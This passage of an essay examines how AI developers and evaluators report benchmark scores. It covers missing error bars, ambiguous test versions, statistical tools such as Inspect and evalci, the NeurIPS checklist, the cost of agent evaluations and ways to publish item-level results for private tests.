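OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, names versions but gives its headline scores without error bars. It reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. That version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, so 98% could mean one failure, in which case the Wilson interval would run from about 88% to 99.6%. OpenAI also states that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, but doesn't give the number of cases alongside, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

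A benchmark's version number can also be too imprecise to show whether two scores are comparable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on the same test with partial credit, and 41.7% when a task counted only if every step was correct. The 72.6% is presumably a partial-credit score, but OpenAI's sentence specifies neither the scoring rule nor the task release, so a reader can't tell how much of the 5.3-point gap between 72.6% and 77.9% comes from the models.

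Reports from independent evaluators also have gaps. In its November article on GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis names the versions of several tests, including AA-Omniscience v1.1 and the hard subset of CritPt v2, but it lists main index scores of 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 with no interval beside either. According to Arawjo, Google DeepMind has reported standard errors for a mathematics system, Scale AI shows a range without defining it, and Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. METR's time horizons were the only results Arawjo had come across with 95% intervals as error bars.

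On this evidence, version numbers are more common than error bars, and properly labelled error bars are rarer still. Outside reviewers have also begun to examine system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are.

### Software and rules

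Evaluation software already automates much of the statistical work. AISI's Inspect harness has a built-in function for the standard error, which Miller found to be correct. Its "epochs" setting runs each item several times and averages the results per item before calculating the error, which avoids the mistake of pooling all the runs. OpenAI's open-source evaluation software uses the bootstrap.

Chandrahas designed the evalci library to produce a sentence ready to use in a paper. An evaluator supplies a table with one row per answer, and a single command returns the gap between two models' scores, its 95% interval, a p-value and the number of items. The library also reads results directly from two widely used harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM.

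The standard columns in that table are the item identifier, model, score, benchmark subset and run number. None holds a date or a version, so an evaluator who relies on the library alone will report the sampling error well but leave out the calibration. Columns for the item, harness and grader versions would be easy to add, and they would let the software block the pairing of results whose versions don't match.

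The NeurIPS conference on machine learning requires authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should explain how they calculated the bars, what variation the bars cover, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and the checklist's example of a justification is that error bars would take too much computing.

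Official guidance, including guidance from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers more of the record but is also voluntary, so the quality of a report still depends mostly on who writes it.

### Costs and objections

Agent evaluations are expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 and an average time of 44 minutes per task in the Intelligence Index. At that price, one run of a 200-task benchmark would cost about $5,300, and five runs about $26,500.

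However, a standard error can be estimated from one run of each task. An evaluator with a fixed budget can also get a smaller standard error by running more tasks once each than by repeating fewer tasks. Suppose 74% of model B's variance comes from differences between tasks. For $5,300, the evaluator could run 40 tasks five times each, with a standard error of 6.4 points, or 200 tasks once each, with a standard error of 3.2. Running 40 of the 200 tasks a second time would add about $1,100 and give a rough estimate of how consistent the model is.

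Miller recommends calculating in advance how many items a comparison needs, which can justify using a random subset. If two models disagree on 13% of tasks, as A and B do, about 95 tasks are enough to detect a true ten-point gap 80% of the time. Detecting a three-point gap that often takes 1,100 or more, and an evaluator may reasonably decide that this would cost too much. The report should then state that the test can't detect small differences.

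Maintainers of a private test can publish results for each item without revealing the questions or answers. A paired comparison needs only a record of which items each model got right, such as the table that evalci uses. Maintainers can also replace the item numbers with random codes, as long as each item keeps the same code for every model.

Publishing correctness records still carries some risk, because a developer who can submit a model many times could vary its answers to a multiple-choice test and learn from the records which ones were correct. Maintainers could limit submissions, or publish only the correlation between each pair of models. For A and B, the correlation is 0.68, and Miller's formula then gives the same 2.5-point standard error for the gap as the full item-by-item calculation. But only someone who has both models' results can calculate the correlation, whereas published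 correctness records would let anyone compare a new model with all the earlier ones.

Most readers want one number, and a record with 11 fields is too long for a headline, so a report can give the score first, with its standard error in parentheses and a link to the full record. The developer needs to assemble the record only once per test, since the versions and limits are usually the same for every model in a table.

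Rounding can make a careful report shorter. Anthropic's headline table gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 90.42% on ARC-AGI-2, next to 90.0% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's ECI for Mythos 5.1 has two decimal places, although the interval is almost 11 points wide. "162 (158 to 169)" would be easier to read and better show how precisely Anthropic knows the score.
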